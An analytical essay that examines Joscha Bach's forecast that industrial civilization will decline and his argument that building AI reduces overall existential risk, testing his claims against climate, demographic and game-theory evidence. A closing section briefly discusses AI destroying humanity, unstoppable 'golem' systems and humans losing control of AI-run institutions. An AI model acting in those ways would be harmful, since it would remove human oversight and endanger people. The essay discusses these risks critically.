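# Joscha Bach on the Decline of Industrial Civilization and AI as a Possible Remedy

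## What Joscha Bach predicts for industrial civilization

Joscha Bach is a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher. In interviews since 2018, he has said that industrial civilization, the fossil-fuelled technological society that began with the Industrial Revolution and now supports billions of people, will probably not last on its present course. He does not blame AI for this, and thinks it may enable humanity, or at least conscious minds of some kind, to survive. Almost all of these remarks come from long podcast interviews recorded years apart, so readers have to piece the prediction together.

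Bach researches how minds work and whether a machine could have one. In *Joscha Bach*, the podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2018) described his field as cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how faculties such as perception, emotion and learning fit together in a single mind. Bach earned his doctorate at Osnabrück, taught there, in Berlin and at the MIT Media Lab, and wrote the book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*. In 2018 he was at Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics. In 2020 the podcaster Lex Fridman introduced him, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Joscha Bach*, as vice-president of research at the AI Foundation. By 2022 he was a principal researcher at Intel, which interviewed him about machine consciousness on its podcast. In June 2025 he spoke at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. None of these posts is in climate science or demography, so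 his forecasts have to be judged by the reasons he gives for them.

### The "longtermist doomer"

Bach's best-known description of his own position is that he is a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Bach was replying to a meme by Michaël Trazzi, host of the podcast The Inside View, that charted people by whether they expected AGI soon and whether they expected it to turn out well by default. Trazzi had heard perhaps an hour of Bach on another podcast and placed him near Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that AI will probably kill everyone.

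This sounds like a contradiction. In arguments about AI, a doomer expects AI to lead to catastrophe, and a longtermist gives great weight to the far future. Someone who was both would normally want AGI stopped, or at least slowed.

Trazzi asked Bach about the label in The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, recorded in 2023. Bach said that people will at some point share the planet with systems that are smarter and more conscious than they are, and that those systems will make many of the decisions that unaugmented humans make now. He said this is doom from a certain perspective, but he expected the systems to make better decisions.

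When asked, Bach explained "doomer" in terms of humans losing control of decisions and did not mention the fall of civilization. He had expressed that pessimism earlier in the same conversation, when he said that "per default, we are dead". Combining the two statements gives the label a more natural sense: the default future is bad, and AGI is the thing most likely to change it. This fits what he has said elsewhere, but it is an interpretation that goes beyond his own explanation.

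### The statements in order

Bach switches between discussing collapse and extinction, sometimes within a sentence, so the two need to be distinguished. Collapse is a large, lasting loss of population, infrastructure and social order that some people survive, while extinction is the death of every human being.

In the earliest statement, from November 2018, Bach told Danaylov that if life were a computer game, the present would be the best level for humanity and also the last, since it "happens against the backdrop of a dying world". Danaylov printed the remark in a list of favourite quotations, without the surrounding conversation, and it includes no date or probability for the end. Taken literally, a last level means extinction or something near it, which is a stronger claim than most of what Bach said afterwards.

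Bach was more careful on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020. He said that with the Industrial Revolution, modern societies had bet that they could control everything. Their culture would die, he said, because they could not. When Fridman asked him to explain, he called this a "suspicion" and said he did not know how it would play out. He was more certain that the present civilization is "not sustainable", and he expected there would probably be fewer people. He left open whether the species would die out.

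Bach was milder in his next conversation with Fridman, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Joscha Bach* of 2021. He said that an exponential curve is usually the start of an S-curve, which levels off, and that the level part tends to be the top of a bump. He thought the United States was "probably at the peak", though he found this very hard to judge from one human life. When Fridman suggested that such declines are harsh and quick, Bach replied that the Roman Empire's took a long time and that future generations may describe a gradual American decline too.

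In the 2021 episode, Bach also mentions global warming wiping out civilization within 100 years, as a hypothetical rather than a forecast. He asks why people who believed this would behave as though the future mattered.

By 2023 Bach no longer spoke of a gradual descent. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he said the comfortable period made possible by fossil fuels would probably end in a way that is "not going to be smooth". On the climate, he expected a catastrophic event rather than an orderly retreat. He also said "if humanity continues, it'll be due to AI". In their interview the same year, Trazzi questioned him harder on many of the same topics.

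This account of the June 2025 talk relies on a news report, Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*. According to the report, Bach considered climate change, supervolcanoes and humanity's "inability to stay aligned with survival" more likely to kill people than a runaway algorithm, and was more afraid that "we don't build AI". On The Vance Crowe Podcast's *Joscha Bach on AI, Religious War, and Cyber Animism*, which may be from 2026, he again said that people should not be afraid of AI. The reasons in the episode's summary are about the present economy, for example that AI creates more jobs than it removes and that a cheap subscription makes it available to almost anyone. In giving these reasons, he neither repeats nor withdraws his forecast about civilization.

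Bach's basic forecast has changed little since 2020. He thinks the present way of living cannot go on and that the likely result is a smaller population. The speed of decline he expects has changed, but this may be less of a reversal than it looks, because his 2021 remarks were mostly about the United States and his 2023 remarks were about the whole world. The role he gives AI has also changed. In 2020, Fridman asked whether AI could help, as part of a longer question about returning to a life closer to nature. Bach replied that nature is not much fun until people have subdued it, and did not address AI. Three years later, he said that humanity's survival depends on AI.

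The recordings are a better authority than the transcripts for Bach's exact words. Software produced the 2020 and 2021 transcripts, which contain many errors and don't name the speakers, so readers have to infer who is talking from context. The official 2023 transcript is human-made, but it gives his central phrase as "per default, that", which makes no sense. Another transcript of the same conversation has "per default dead", which matches what he told Trazzi.

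### Four claims in one phrase

Bach uses the phrase "dead by default" for the idea that humanity's present course will end badly unless something changes it. He has applied it to at least four claims, which differ greatly in how soon they would come true and how sure he is of them.

Bach told Trazzi on The Inside View that even the best life ends in old age, pain and disease, and that "you are completely dead by default". He expected to die within about 30 years, and treated individual death as 100 percent certain unless AGI changed that. Nobody disputes that people die, but this is not evidence for his other claims, since everyone alive in 1700 has died and there are far more people now.

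**The present civilization collapses.** Bach argues for this claim more than any other. He told Trazzi that whatever is going to "kill us" need not mean "full on extinction". He expects the end of a peaceful technological civilization with plenty of food. His time scales are loose. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, he said he thought that in 100 years many areas around the equator would be livable only with constant air conditioning. He added that even if the total population held up, most people alive today would have no descendants by then. He told Trazzi that people might not be able to sustain technology for many more decades. He usually qualifies his predictions with "probably" or "quite likely". At least in 2020, he did not think collapse would be final, and said the end of this civilization was not his main concern "because we will invent a new one".

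**The human species ends.** On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, Bach said that a crash could also bring extinction, but "probably not near term", and that he did not have high hopes of humans being around in a million years. Speaking with Trazzi, he used a timescale of tens of millions of years. He points out that most species on Earth last only a while before others replace them, so one can doubt that humans will last another million years without holding any special view of industry or fossil fuels. He also allows that humanity might end without a catastrophe, by slowly changing into something unrecognizable.

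In 2020 Bach worried more about a reset of complex life on Earth than about the fall of civilization. He suggested that acidifying oceans might kill the plankton, cyanobacteria might take over, and the air might become unbreathable, which would be "a major reboot of most complex organisms on Earth". He gave no date and did not know the probability, but the idea did not seem outlandish to him given the scale of the changes already under way. He told Trazzi, however, that a disaster that wiped out life and left nothing behind was extremely unlikely, and told Fridman the same year that he did not think life on Earth would end with humans.

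A reset of the kind Bach describes would kill every human and so end civilization, but industrial society could also break down without killing everyone. Nearly all of his firmest statements are about the breakdown, and even a good argument for that is little evidence of whether anyone would survive.

Bach does not always keep the claims apart. When Trazzi asked whether any event, or any feat of global coordination, would change his mind about humans being dead by default, Bach said that he could be wrong in many ways, then went straight on to talk about individuals dying of old age. Trazzi then asked whether he would be more hopeful, and willing to delay AI, if a thousand people lived on Mars by 2030 and parents could edit their children's genomes. Bach replied by asking whether the AI might have better opinions about this than people do. He never named an observation that would count against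 his forecast, which makes it hard to test.

### No number for this century

Trazzi had already pointed out that the phrase "dead by default" is unclear about timing. Over millions of years, he said, the chances of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war add up, so in that sense humanity may well be dead by default. But people may take the phrase to mean death within 100 or 200 years from something other than AI, which is a much bigger claim. Bach replied with his distinction between losing a civilization and losing the species, which doesn't settle the timescale.

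Trazzi asked Bach for the probability that half the people now alive would die within 50 years from causes other than AI. Bach said, "I cannot put any numbers on this." He explained that science fiction's forecasts 50 years ahead are usually terrible because too many factors interact. Cooling the planet with aerosols might work, for instance, but he could not say whether countries would coordinate on it. Trazzi granted that global warming was some evidence, but thought a claim that everyone would die by default needed much stronger support.

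Bach gave a different kind of refusal in 2020, when Fridman asked what he would bet on as the cause of humanity's self-destruction and whether he would put it above 50 percent. Bach said that bets were the wrong approach, since nothing anyone bets on is likely to matter after they win. This is a fair objection to betting, because nobody could collect the winnings, but it doesn't answer Fridman's question. Someone choosing between two policies needs some idea of the odds even if there is no payout.

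In the same 2020 conversation, Bach called the probability that technology would outrun the overuse of resources "relatively low". In 2023 Fridman asked him to make the best case that humanity would keep stopping just short of the cliff. Bach thought this possible but unlikely, and said that a shift to a world with fewer people was more likely than not. This is the closest he comes to giving a figure, and it implies a probability above 50 percent for something like collapse, with no deadline.

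The figure Bach did give is for doom in the physical universe. Near the end of the 2023 interview, Trazzi read out a listener's question about p(doom), a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Bach said that the probability of doom in the physical universe is one, "on a long enough timescale". In the published transcript he then adds "Let's say in like a hundred years", which would make him certain of doom within a century. Trazzi probably said that line to narrow the question, since the speaker labels go wrong at this point and the transcript has already run Trazzi's question into one of Bach's answers. Bach replied that a hundred years may make no difference, because even in the best case people gradually evolve into something they would no longer care about. He added that this was not doom in the sense of being bad.

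A probability of one over unlimited time cannot guide a decision about this century, and a little arithmetic shows why. If the chance of catastrophe is *h* in every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Take two invented worlds. In the first, *h* is one in a million, so the risk over a century is about 0.01 percent. In the second, *h* is one in a hundred, and the risk over a century is about 63 percent. People in the first world could reasonably plan for their great-grandchildren, while people in the second would be in an emergency. Yet as *T* grows without limit, the probability goes to one in both, and Bach's answer describes them equally well. (If the yearly risk kept shrinking fast enough, say because people had spread far beyond Earth, the total might never reach one at all.)

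The problem is worse for a choice about AI, which should depend on the difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it over a period that people alive now can affect. If doom is certain in the long run either way, both risks are 100% and the difference is zero.

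## Why he expects industrial civilization to fail

Bach gives no odds or deadline, so his forecast has to be judged by his reasons. He has never set them out in order, but they form a coherent argument. In his view, people are living off a finite stock of fuel, the damage shows up late, and the climate is already changing. Countries have reasons not to hold back, their institutions are getting worse at fixing mistakes, and technology is not advancing fast enough to compensate.

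### Living off a stock

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Bach said that "we burned 100 million years worth of trees to get everybody plumbing". By his account, the world's population hovered between 300 and 400 million from about the year 1 until the Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution, when productivity rose enough for people to feed all their children. He thinks the result is overshoot, which means that people use resources faster than they renew, or produce waste faster than the planet can absorb it, so the planet cannot keep supporting the current population.

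His population figures are roughly right for the Middle Ages but too low for the centuries that followed. Historical demographers usually estimate 170 to 300 million people in the year 1, 450 to 500 million around 1500, and about 600 million in 1700. More than 8 billion people are alive now. The population was already growing before people burned coal on a large scale, but most of the thirteenfold rise since 1700 came afterwards.

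The word "trees" is also inaccurate, because only coal formed mostly from land plants. Oil and gas formed mostly from plankton and algae. Much coal is still in the ground, so the world will probably run out of safe places to put carbon dioxide before it runs out of fuel.

Bach's basic point still holds after these corrections. *Burning Buried Sunshine* (Dukes, 2003) calculated that the fossil fuels burned in 1997 came from ancient organic matter containing over 400 times the carbon that Earth's plants and algae now add in a year's growth. Food production also depends on fossil fuels. *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which manufacturers make mostly from natural gas and coal, fed nearly half of humanity. Manufacturers can also make it with clean electricity, though this usually costs more.

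Bach's argument about children is weaker. He defined poverty as having as many children as you can feed before they die, which is close to the view of the English economist Thomas Malthus. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* describes the Malthusian trap, in which population grows exponentially and resources only linearly, so population soon reaches the limit and misery stops further growth. But Bach himself explained that most American families stop well before that point because another child would be a big economic hit. The United Nations' 2024 projections have world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then slowly falling, with no famine needed. Consumption per person could still keep rising.

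The physicist Tom Murphy argues on his blog, Do the Math, that growth in physical terms cannot continue for centuries more, and the arithmetic supports this. At 2.3 percent a year, energy use grows about tenfold each century. People now use energy at a rate of roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. At that growth rate, human energy use would match the sunlight absorbed in under 400 years.

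So growth will end, but it could level off instead of crashing. Bach told Trazzi on The Inside View that things that rise very fast tend to "come down pretty hard", and called this the nature of things. That rule of thumb has many exceptions, so he still needs to explain how the end of growth would lead to a crash.

### How delay turns growth into a crash

The best-known mechanism comes from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Bach has cited. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at MIT wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. Their computer model, World3, tracks population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. If people carry on as before, it produces a rise and then a decline, in roughly these steps:

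1. Industry makes goods, including the machines for more industry, so it grows faster as it gets bigger. Population also feeds its own growth.
2. Companies extract the easiest resources first. Each further tonne takes more machinery and energy.
3. Extraction uses up investment that would have replaced worn-out machines. When machines wear out faster than people replace them, industry shrinks.
4. Farms lose fertiliser, fuel and equipment, while pollution released years earlier reduces harvests and harms health.
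5. Population keeps rising for a while because earlier, larger generations are having children. Then food shortages and failing health services push up the death rate.

The third step is the turning point. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. People consume 70, extraction uses 5, and the other 25 go into new machines. If 20 units' worth of machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows by 5. If extraction later uses 15, only 15 are left for new machines, and the stock shrinks by 5 a year even though people still consume 70.

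Delays make this worse. If pollution did its harm at once and people reacted immediately, growth could level off near the limit. When the harm takes decades to appear, people pass the limit without noticing. In World3, they then deplete the soil and resources they need, which lowers the limit.

Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) found that data from recent decades most closely matched two World3 scenarios. Growth halts in both, but only one leads to a steep collapse. *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), by Arjuna Nebel and colleagues, adjusted the model's settings to fit newer data and got the same overshoot and collapse as the original run, but with higher peaks that came a few years later.

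These results are weaker support than they sound. The scenarios look much alike until about 2020, so most of the data cover the period when nearly every scenario rises, and a good fit there is little evidence about the later decline. World3 also treats the world as one region and its non-renewable resources as one pool, so it can't represent a country replacing coal with solar power in any detail. Herrington does not think collapse is inevitable either. The introduction to Accidental Gods' *#189 Five Insights for Avoiding Global Collapse with economist Gaya Herrington* summarizes her message as "there is still time", if people work together. Even in the original run, the population falls but is still in the billions in 2100.

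### Heat and the closed cooling chain

In 2020 Bach told Fridman that he worried less about global warming itself than about how much people would have to rely on machines to survive it. Meat has to stay cold from the slaughterhouse to the supermarket, or it spoils. Bach thinks people in hot regions will live in a similar "closed cooling chain", moving from a cooled bedroom to a cooled car, office and shop. This works as long as the power stays on and refrigerated trucks keep arriving. If erratic weather also ruined open-air farming, a region could lose its cooling and its food together.

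He based this on wet-bulb temperature, which is what a thermometer shows when wrapped in wet cloth with air moving past it. Evaporation cools the cloth as sweat cools skin. Less water evaporates in humid air, so the reading is higher. Bach said that at a reading of about 35°C, even a healthy person in the shade would die within hours because sweat could no longer cool the body.

The figure is a theoretical ceiling, and Bach was, if anything, too optimistic about it, since experiments and modelling put the danger lower. In *Evaluating the 35°C Wet-Bulb Temperature Adaptability Threshold for Young, Healthy Subjects* (2022), Daniel Vecellio and colleagues had volunteers do light activity in a chamber and raised the heat or humidity until their core temperature began to climb steadily. This happened at wet-bulb readings of about 30 to 31°C in humid air, and at 25 to 28°C in hot, dry air. The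 body stops coping at these points, before the heat becomes fatal. In *A Physiological Approach for Assessing Human Survivability and Liveability to Heat in a Changing Climate* (2023), Jennifer Vanos and colleagues modelled survival over six hours in the shade. Their limits ran from about 26 to 34°C for young adults and from 22 to 34°C for older ones, depending on humidity.

Bach was too pessimistic about what happens when air conditioning fails. He said that people in parts of Arizona could not survive a few days without it. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone et al., 2023) simulated a multi-day blackout in Phoenix during a heat wave and estimated that about half the city would need emergency care and nearly 13,000 people would die. Those deaths would be a terrible disaster, but they would amount to less than 1 percent of the city's population.

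### Tipping points, net zero and carbon capture

Bach has also said that the climate's tipping points were in the late 1980s, and that ending emissions now would not reverse the damage. A tipping point is a threshold past which a change sustains itself. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which makes it melt faster.

The date is hard to defend. By then the world had warmed by about half a degree Celsius since pre-industrial times. *Exceeding 1.5°C Global Warming Could Trigger Multiple Climate Tipping Points* (David Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2022) puts the lowest plausible threshold for any major system at 0.8°C. That figure is for the Greenland ice sheet, for which the best estimate is 1.5°C. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Timothy Lenton and colleagues) reports that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point at about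 1.4°C of warming. Bach may have meant that the late 1980s were the last chance for gradual emissions cuts to keep the climate safe, which is easier to defend.

Nobody can give exact dates. In an interview with McKenzie (2025), *Notoriously difficult to investigate and even more difficult to predict*, the climate scientist Thomas Stocker described how an ecosystem can break down when its more heat-sensitive species move to cooler places and the rest stay. Leopoldina's *Aerosols, Greenhouse Gases, Tipping Points* lists the timing of irreversible events, such as the melting of ice sheets, as an open research question. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't support Bach's date.

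Bach is right that stopping emissions would not undo the damage, but it would nearly stop the warming. In *Climate Change 2021*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, concluded that once carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, any further temperature change from them is likely to be under 0.3°C in either direction over the following decades. Temperatures would stay high for centuries and the seas would keep rising, but each tonne that people avoid emitting lowers the final temperature.

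A collapse of ocean life could starve a great many people, but it would not make the air unbreathable. Bach imagines that outcome as the last step of the ocean disaster he fears most. The cyanobacteria he expects to take over in that scenario also make oxygen, and the atmosphere holds so much of it that burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about 0.1 percent.

Bach also told Trazzi that an industrial plant capturing carbon must use more energy than people got from burning it. This is true if the plant turns carbon dioxide back into fuel, because that takes at least as much energy as burning the fuel released. But a plant that stores carbon dioxide underground leaves the molecule intact and only has to separate, compress and move the gas.

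| For each tonne of carbon dioxide | Approximate energy (billion joules) |
|---|---|
| Heat released by burning coal | 10–11 |
| Theoretical minimum to turn the gas back into solid carbon | 9 |
| Capture from a coal plant's chimney, with compression | 3–4 |
| Capture from open air | 6–10 |

The IPCC's *Carbon Dioxide Capture and Storage* (2005) estimated that a new conventional coal plant with capture needs 24 to 40 percent more fuel to produce the same electricity. That is a large increase, but far below the more than 100 percent that Bach's claim implies. His claim is closer to the truth for capture from open air, which can use nearly all the heat that the coal gave. His advice to leave the coal in the ground is sound either way. He also suggested growing forests and sinking the wood in the deep sea, where it would not rot. His energy objection would not apply to that method, because sunlight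 would supply most of the energy.

### Locusts and the prisoner's dilemma

Bach says people don't cut emissions faster to stop the warming because humanity is in "locust mode". He told Trazzi that locusts are normally harmless grasshoppers, but some of them, perhaps through a mutation, start to breed fast and strip the land. The others have to join in or leave no descendants, and all of them go hungry for years. Similarly, he said, a country that held back would be overtaken by others that did not.

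Bach asked listeners to correct him on the biology. Every desert locust carries the genes for both the solitary and swarming forms, and crowding, not mutation, switches it from one to the other. Michael Anstey and colleagues (2009) showed in *Serotonin Mediates Behavioral Gregarization Underlying Swarm Formation in Desert Locusts* that the chemical serotonin starts the change within hours of locusts touching and seeing one another. Swarming females usually lay fewer, larger eggs than solitary ones, so the switch does not make them breed faster. Good rains build up the numbers beforehand. Young locusts do march partly because the ones behind will bite them if they stop, which suits Bach's point.

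His argument rests on the prisoner's dilemma, not on insects. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but if both are selfish, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two countries, A and B, can each restrain or expand their use of resources. The first number in each pair is what A gets.

| | B restrains | B expands |
|---|---|---|
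| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A expands | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by expanding and 3 by restraining. If B expands, A gets 1 by expanding and 0 by restraining. So A expands either way, and so does B. Each ends up with 1, though both would have gotten 3 by restraining.

Now suppose someone fines each country 2 for expanding. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by expanding. If B expands, A gets 0 by restraining itself and loses 1 by expanding. Restraint is now better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Bach described government in these terms to Fridman in 2020, calling it, in game theory, "an agent that imposes an offset on your payout matrix". His example was flying. If one worried person stays at home, the plane takes off anyway, so it takes a government to make flying more expensive for everyone.

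There is no world government to fine countries. In 2021 Bach said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody can resolve a prisoner's dilemma without some outside control that imitates an endless game. That claim is too strong, because countries deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that in the example above each country restrains itself until the other expands, then expands forever. A country that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain on average if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another.

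Countries did something like this under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. They phased out nearly all of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the agreement, which worked like the fine. Carbon dioxide is harder to phase out, since nearly every industry emits it and much of the harm falls on people not yet born. But the payoffs are changing here too, because electricity from new solar plants costs about 90 percent less than in 2010. A country that switches alone no longer gives up as much as Bach's comparison assumes.

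### Institutions that do not correct themselves

A fine helps only if a government sets it well and changes it when it doesn't work. Bach doubts that governments can do this, but he argues for some of his complaints much more fully than for others.

Bach goes into most detail on rent-seeking, which means making money by bending the rules in your favour without producing more. In the 2021 conversation, he said that the US Food and Drug Administration largely protects health-care providers from competition, and that the number of administrators has grown much faster than the number of doctors and nurses. He described a hospital that bills an insurer $20,000 for a scan costing perhaps $600. He blamed incentives, not malice.

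He also argued that laws should state what they are meant to achieve and lapse if they fail to achieve it. He pointed to the pandemic, asking whether anyone had been held responsible for blocking tests or failing to protect nursing homes. This is a fair criticism of many laws, but some governments do check. Since 1977, a Texas commission has reviewed state agencies, most of which close on a set date unless lawmakers renew them.

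Bach said that leaders lack long-range plans because the future has changed faster since the Second World War than anyone could forecast, but he gave no examples. He also gave no evidence that the United States was becoming a low-trust society, though there is evidence for it. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, the share of people saying that most others can be trusted fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018. His complaint that the sciences no longer fit together is also mostly assertion. He came closest to an argument in 2020, when he said that scientists now define themselves by their methods and make small improvements with diminishing returns.

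Nearly all of this is about the United States. When Bach criticized American health care, he added that people in other industrialized countries live longer and that their health care costs much less. If so, industrial civilization does not inevitably cause the decline he describes, and Americans could copy what works elsewhere.

He views regulation more favorably when he talks about the internet. He told Trazzi that internet laws developed in response to things that had gone wrong, and that they limit the harm "quite effectively". But waiting for harm before acting works best when the harm shows up quickly. The harm from carbon dioxide builds up for decades and then lasts for centuries, which is a better argument for Bach's pessimism than anything he says about hospitals.

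### Whether technology can win the race

The remaining way out is invention, but as of 2020 Bach thought technology would probably not advance fast enough to offset overuse, because American innovation had been stagnating since roughly the 1970s. He considered the microprocessor a major step but said that what followed was mostly scaling up. In his view, someone who had died in the 1970s at the top of their field would not need to read many books to catch up if they came back.

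Economists have found a real slowdown. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon showed that the part of US growth not explained by extra labour and capital has run since 1970 at about a third of its 1920–1970 pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept doubling because companies kept hiring more researchers. Bach was right that each advance takes more work, but this doesn't mean that advances will stop.

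His remark about catching up on a few books now looks wrong, at least for computing. He began to change his view within about a year. In 2021 he called GPT-3, an early large language model, amazing, and said he would not be surprised if AI that writes code proved revolutionary. In 2023 he told Trazzi that AI progress was not plateauing. By late 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics and often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

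This badly weakens the stagnation premise, though it doesn't settle whether AI can outpace the decline. Power grids and fertiliser plants take years to build and need funding, whereas a proof is finished once someone has checked it. If AI makes energy and goods cheaper, people may also use more of them.

### Damage, collapse or extinction

The evidence for serious damage from climate change is strong and does not depend on Bach's more doubtful claims. It comes from the warming already under way, the known limits of human heat tolerance, and the slow pace of emissions cuts so far.

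Collapse would also require the failures to spread from one region to the next faster than people could repair them, for years. World3 and the cooling chain each describe a way this could happen, but neither shows that it is more likely than not, which is what Bach believes. He has good reasons to think that countries will act late, but his prediction requires them to act too late nearly everywhere, and the ozone treaty and cheap solar power are evidence against that.

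His fossil-fuel premise makes a collapse look harder to reverse. He has said that people would invent a new civilization, but they would have to do so without the rich, shallow coal that fueled the start of this one. They would still have books, scrap metal and some working knowledge of electricity, so it's hard to say how much the lack of such coal would hold them back.

If the world supported 300 to 400 million people before industry, as Bach says, then losing industry would not by itself cause human extinction. A fall from 8 billion to 400 million, through deaths and fewer births, would cut the population by 95 percent and be the worst disaster in human history. But about as many people would remain as were alive in the Middle Ages, on a hotter planet with poorer soils. Extinction would require a further cause, and the only one Bach describes in any detail is the failure of the oceans.

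## Whether building AI lowers or raises the total risk

Bach's remedy for a failing civilization is to build AI soon. In a talk at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, probably in late May 2025, he said that "the existential risks without AI are much higher than with AI". Benzinga reported the talk on 2 June and dated it to the previous week.

The claim compares two totals. Without AI, people face the background risk, meaning the chance of collapse or extinction from causes other than AI. With AI, they face whatever background risk is left, plus the danger from AI itself. Bach's remarks in Benzinga's report and his interviews add up to an argument in four steps:

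1. Something will eventually drive humanity extinct. Bach calls this certain "over a long enough time span".
2. Technology has given people a temporary "bubble" of safety from predators and hunger, and it will burst.
3. AI can prevent much of what would otherwise kill them, for instance by inventing defences on the scale of a planet. Nothing else credibly can.
4. AI creates less danger than it removes.

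Bach expects extinction eventually with or without AI, so whether building AI lowers the total risk depends on whether it removes more danger than it adds during the period people are planning for. He gives no figure for either amount.

The risk from a given threat depends heavily on the period considered. Bach listed supervolcanoes among the threats, and in *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the risk during a ten-year wait for a safer AI would be about 1 in 100,000.

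### Saving people or saving minds

Bach hopes that AI will rescue human civilization. He also hopes that it will carry consciousness beyond humans, with artificial minds continuing what he values after people have changed, merged with them or disappeared. He often moves between the two hopes in one conversation.

Several of Bach's statements are clearly about people. On The Inside View in 2023, he imagined everyone asking a private AI what a purchase, a business decision or a life choice would do to the species. He also said people can survive only if innovation outpaces whatever is getting worse. His example was self-driving cars, which could give Americans the public transport they no longer manage to build. In 2025 he told The Recursive's *TEDAI Vienna* that he would prefer a world "in which we stay in charge". On Info-Tech Research Group's podcast *Digital Disruption*, probably in 2026,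 he said "universal basic intelligence" might draw voters away from populism and help societies hold together.

In the Inside View interview, Bach also spoke about minds in general. He said that life would enter its next stage if new kinds of molecules could think, feel and be conscious, and he thought it wrong to lock everything into humanity's "primitive current state".

Bach's 2023 remark that "if humanity continues, it'll be due to AI" expresses hope for people. It implies that humanity needs AI to survive, but not that survival is likely once AI exists.

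If AI peacefully replaced everyone, human civilization would have failed, but someone content for AI to succeed humanity would count that outcome as a success. Someone who wants people to survive therefore can't rely on that person's low estimate of AI risk.

Human civilization and consciousness also face different levels of risk without AI. Bach expects smarter species to follow humans, whatever causes our extinction, and he thinks a disaster that wipes out all life is extremely unlikely. If he is right, consciousness on Earth is in little danger without AI, and the urgency in his argument comes almost entirely from the threat to human civilization.

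### Whether better forecasts would save civilization

Bach's hope for civilization rests partly on AI that can forecast the results of people's choices better than they can. Good forecasters are scarce, and software that matched them could advise millions of people at once. But Bach wants forecasts of what today's choices will do over decades. Forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

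Better forecasts also don't change the incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries can know every payoff, and each still does better by expanding. An AI that told them the consequences would only confirm what they knew. To get them to cooperate, it would have to change the payoffs, perhaps by making clean energy cheaper or by detecting countries that cheat.

A better answer than forecasting is Bach's suggestion on *Digital Disruption* that AI could let everyone make "meaningful contracts with everybody else", because each side would have the competence to work through the details. Citizens could also use AI to inspect the tax office as closely as the tax office inspects them. Well-monitored contracts would work like the fine that makes restraint worthwhile. Between countries, though, someone still has to impose the penalty, and a government that wants to cheat can use AI to hide the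 cheating.

AI's own use of energy is too small to decide the question. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. Those figures include computing other than AI. The agency put the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly half a percent of the total from burning fuel. It also estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 percent in 2035. That would outweigh the emissions from data centres, but only if companies and governments adopt the applications, and most energy-related emissions would remain.

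### The dangers he grants

Bach thinks AI could be dangerous. He told Trazzi on The Inside View that AGI destroying humanity in a hostile act was possible but "not super likely". He has also warned about two dangers that don't require AI to be hostile or even conscious: "golem" systems, which follow a script that nobody can stop, and people losing control of processes their lives depend on.

In an undated video for Big Think, Bach compared the fear of strong AI with the fear of big corporations. Corporations already have goals that differ from those of their employees, usually outlast people, and are very hard for one person to oppose. But as Bach pointed out, corporations rely on humans to make their decisions, so employees can refuse an order or report a crime, a check that would be lost if AI ran the corporation.

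Bach also worries about the conditions in which people build AI. He asked Trazzi whether it would be "born in adversarial circumstances" or in ones where people understand what it is doing. His account of the arms race makes adversarial circumstances more likely. Once a weapon like the atomic bomb is possible, he said, the leading powers will not agree to do without it, and AGI gives them the same incentive. If so, rival countries will build AI in a hurry and partly for use against each other, unless someone changes the incentives.

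On *Digital Disruption*, Bach said AI had turned out "a lot safer and more equitable" than he expected. He called current systems idiot savants and compared them to very smart interns. He was still worried about governments using AI for surveillance, and said Russia already used cameras to predict who was on the way to a protest.

Bach's argument, though, depends on an AI that could remove a large share of the background risk. Such an AI would have to be far more capable than the systems that reassured him, and their good behaviour is only weak evidence of how it would behave.

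Bach might reply that people are not safe either. When Fridman asked him in 2021 whether he would still be comfortable with the human, Bach said it was very difficult to say whether he trusted people, because he thought they mostly did what their incentives rewarded. But the people who build AI have incentives too, and they can pass the results on to their machines.

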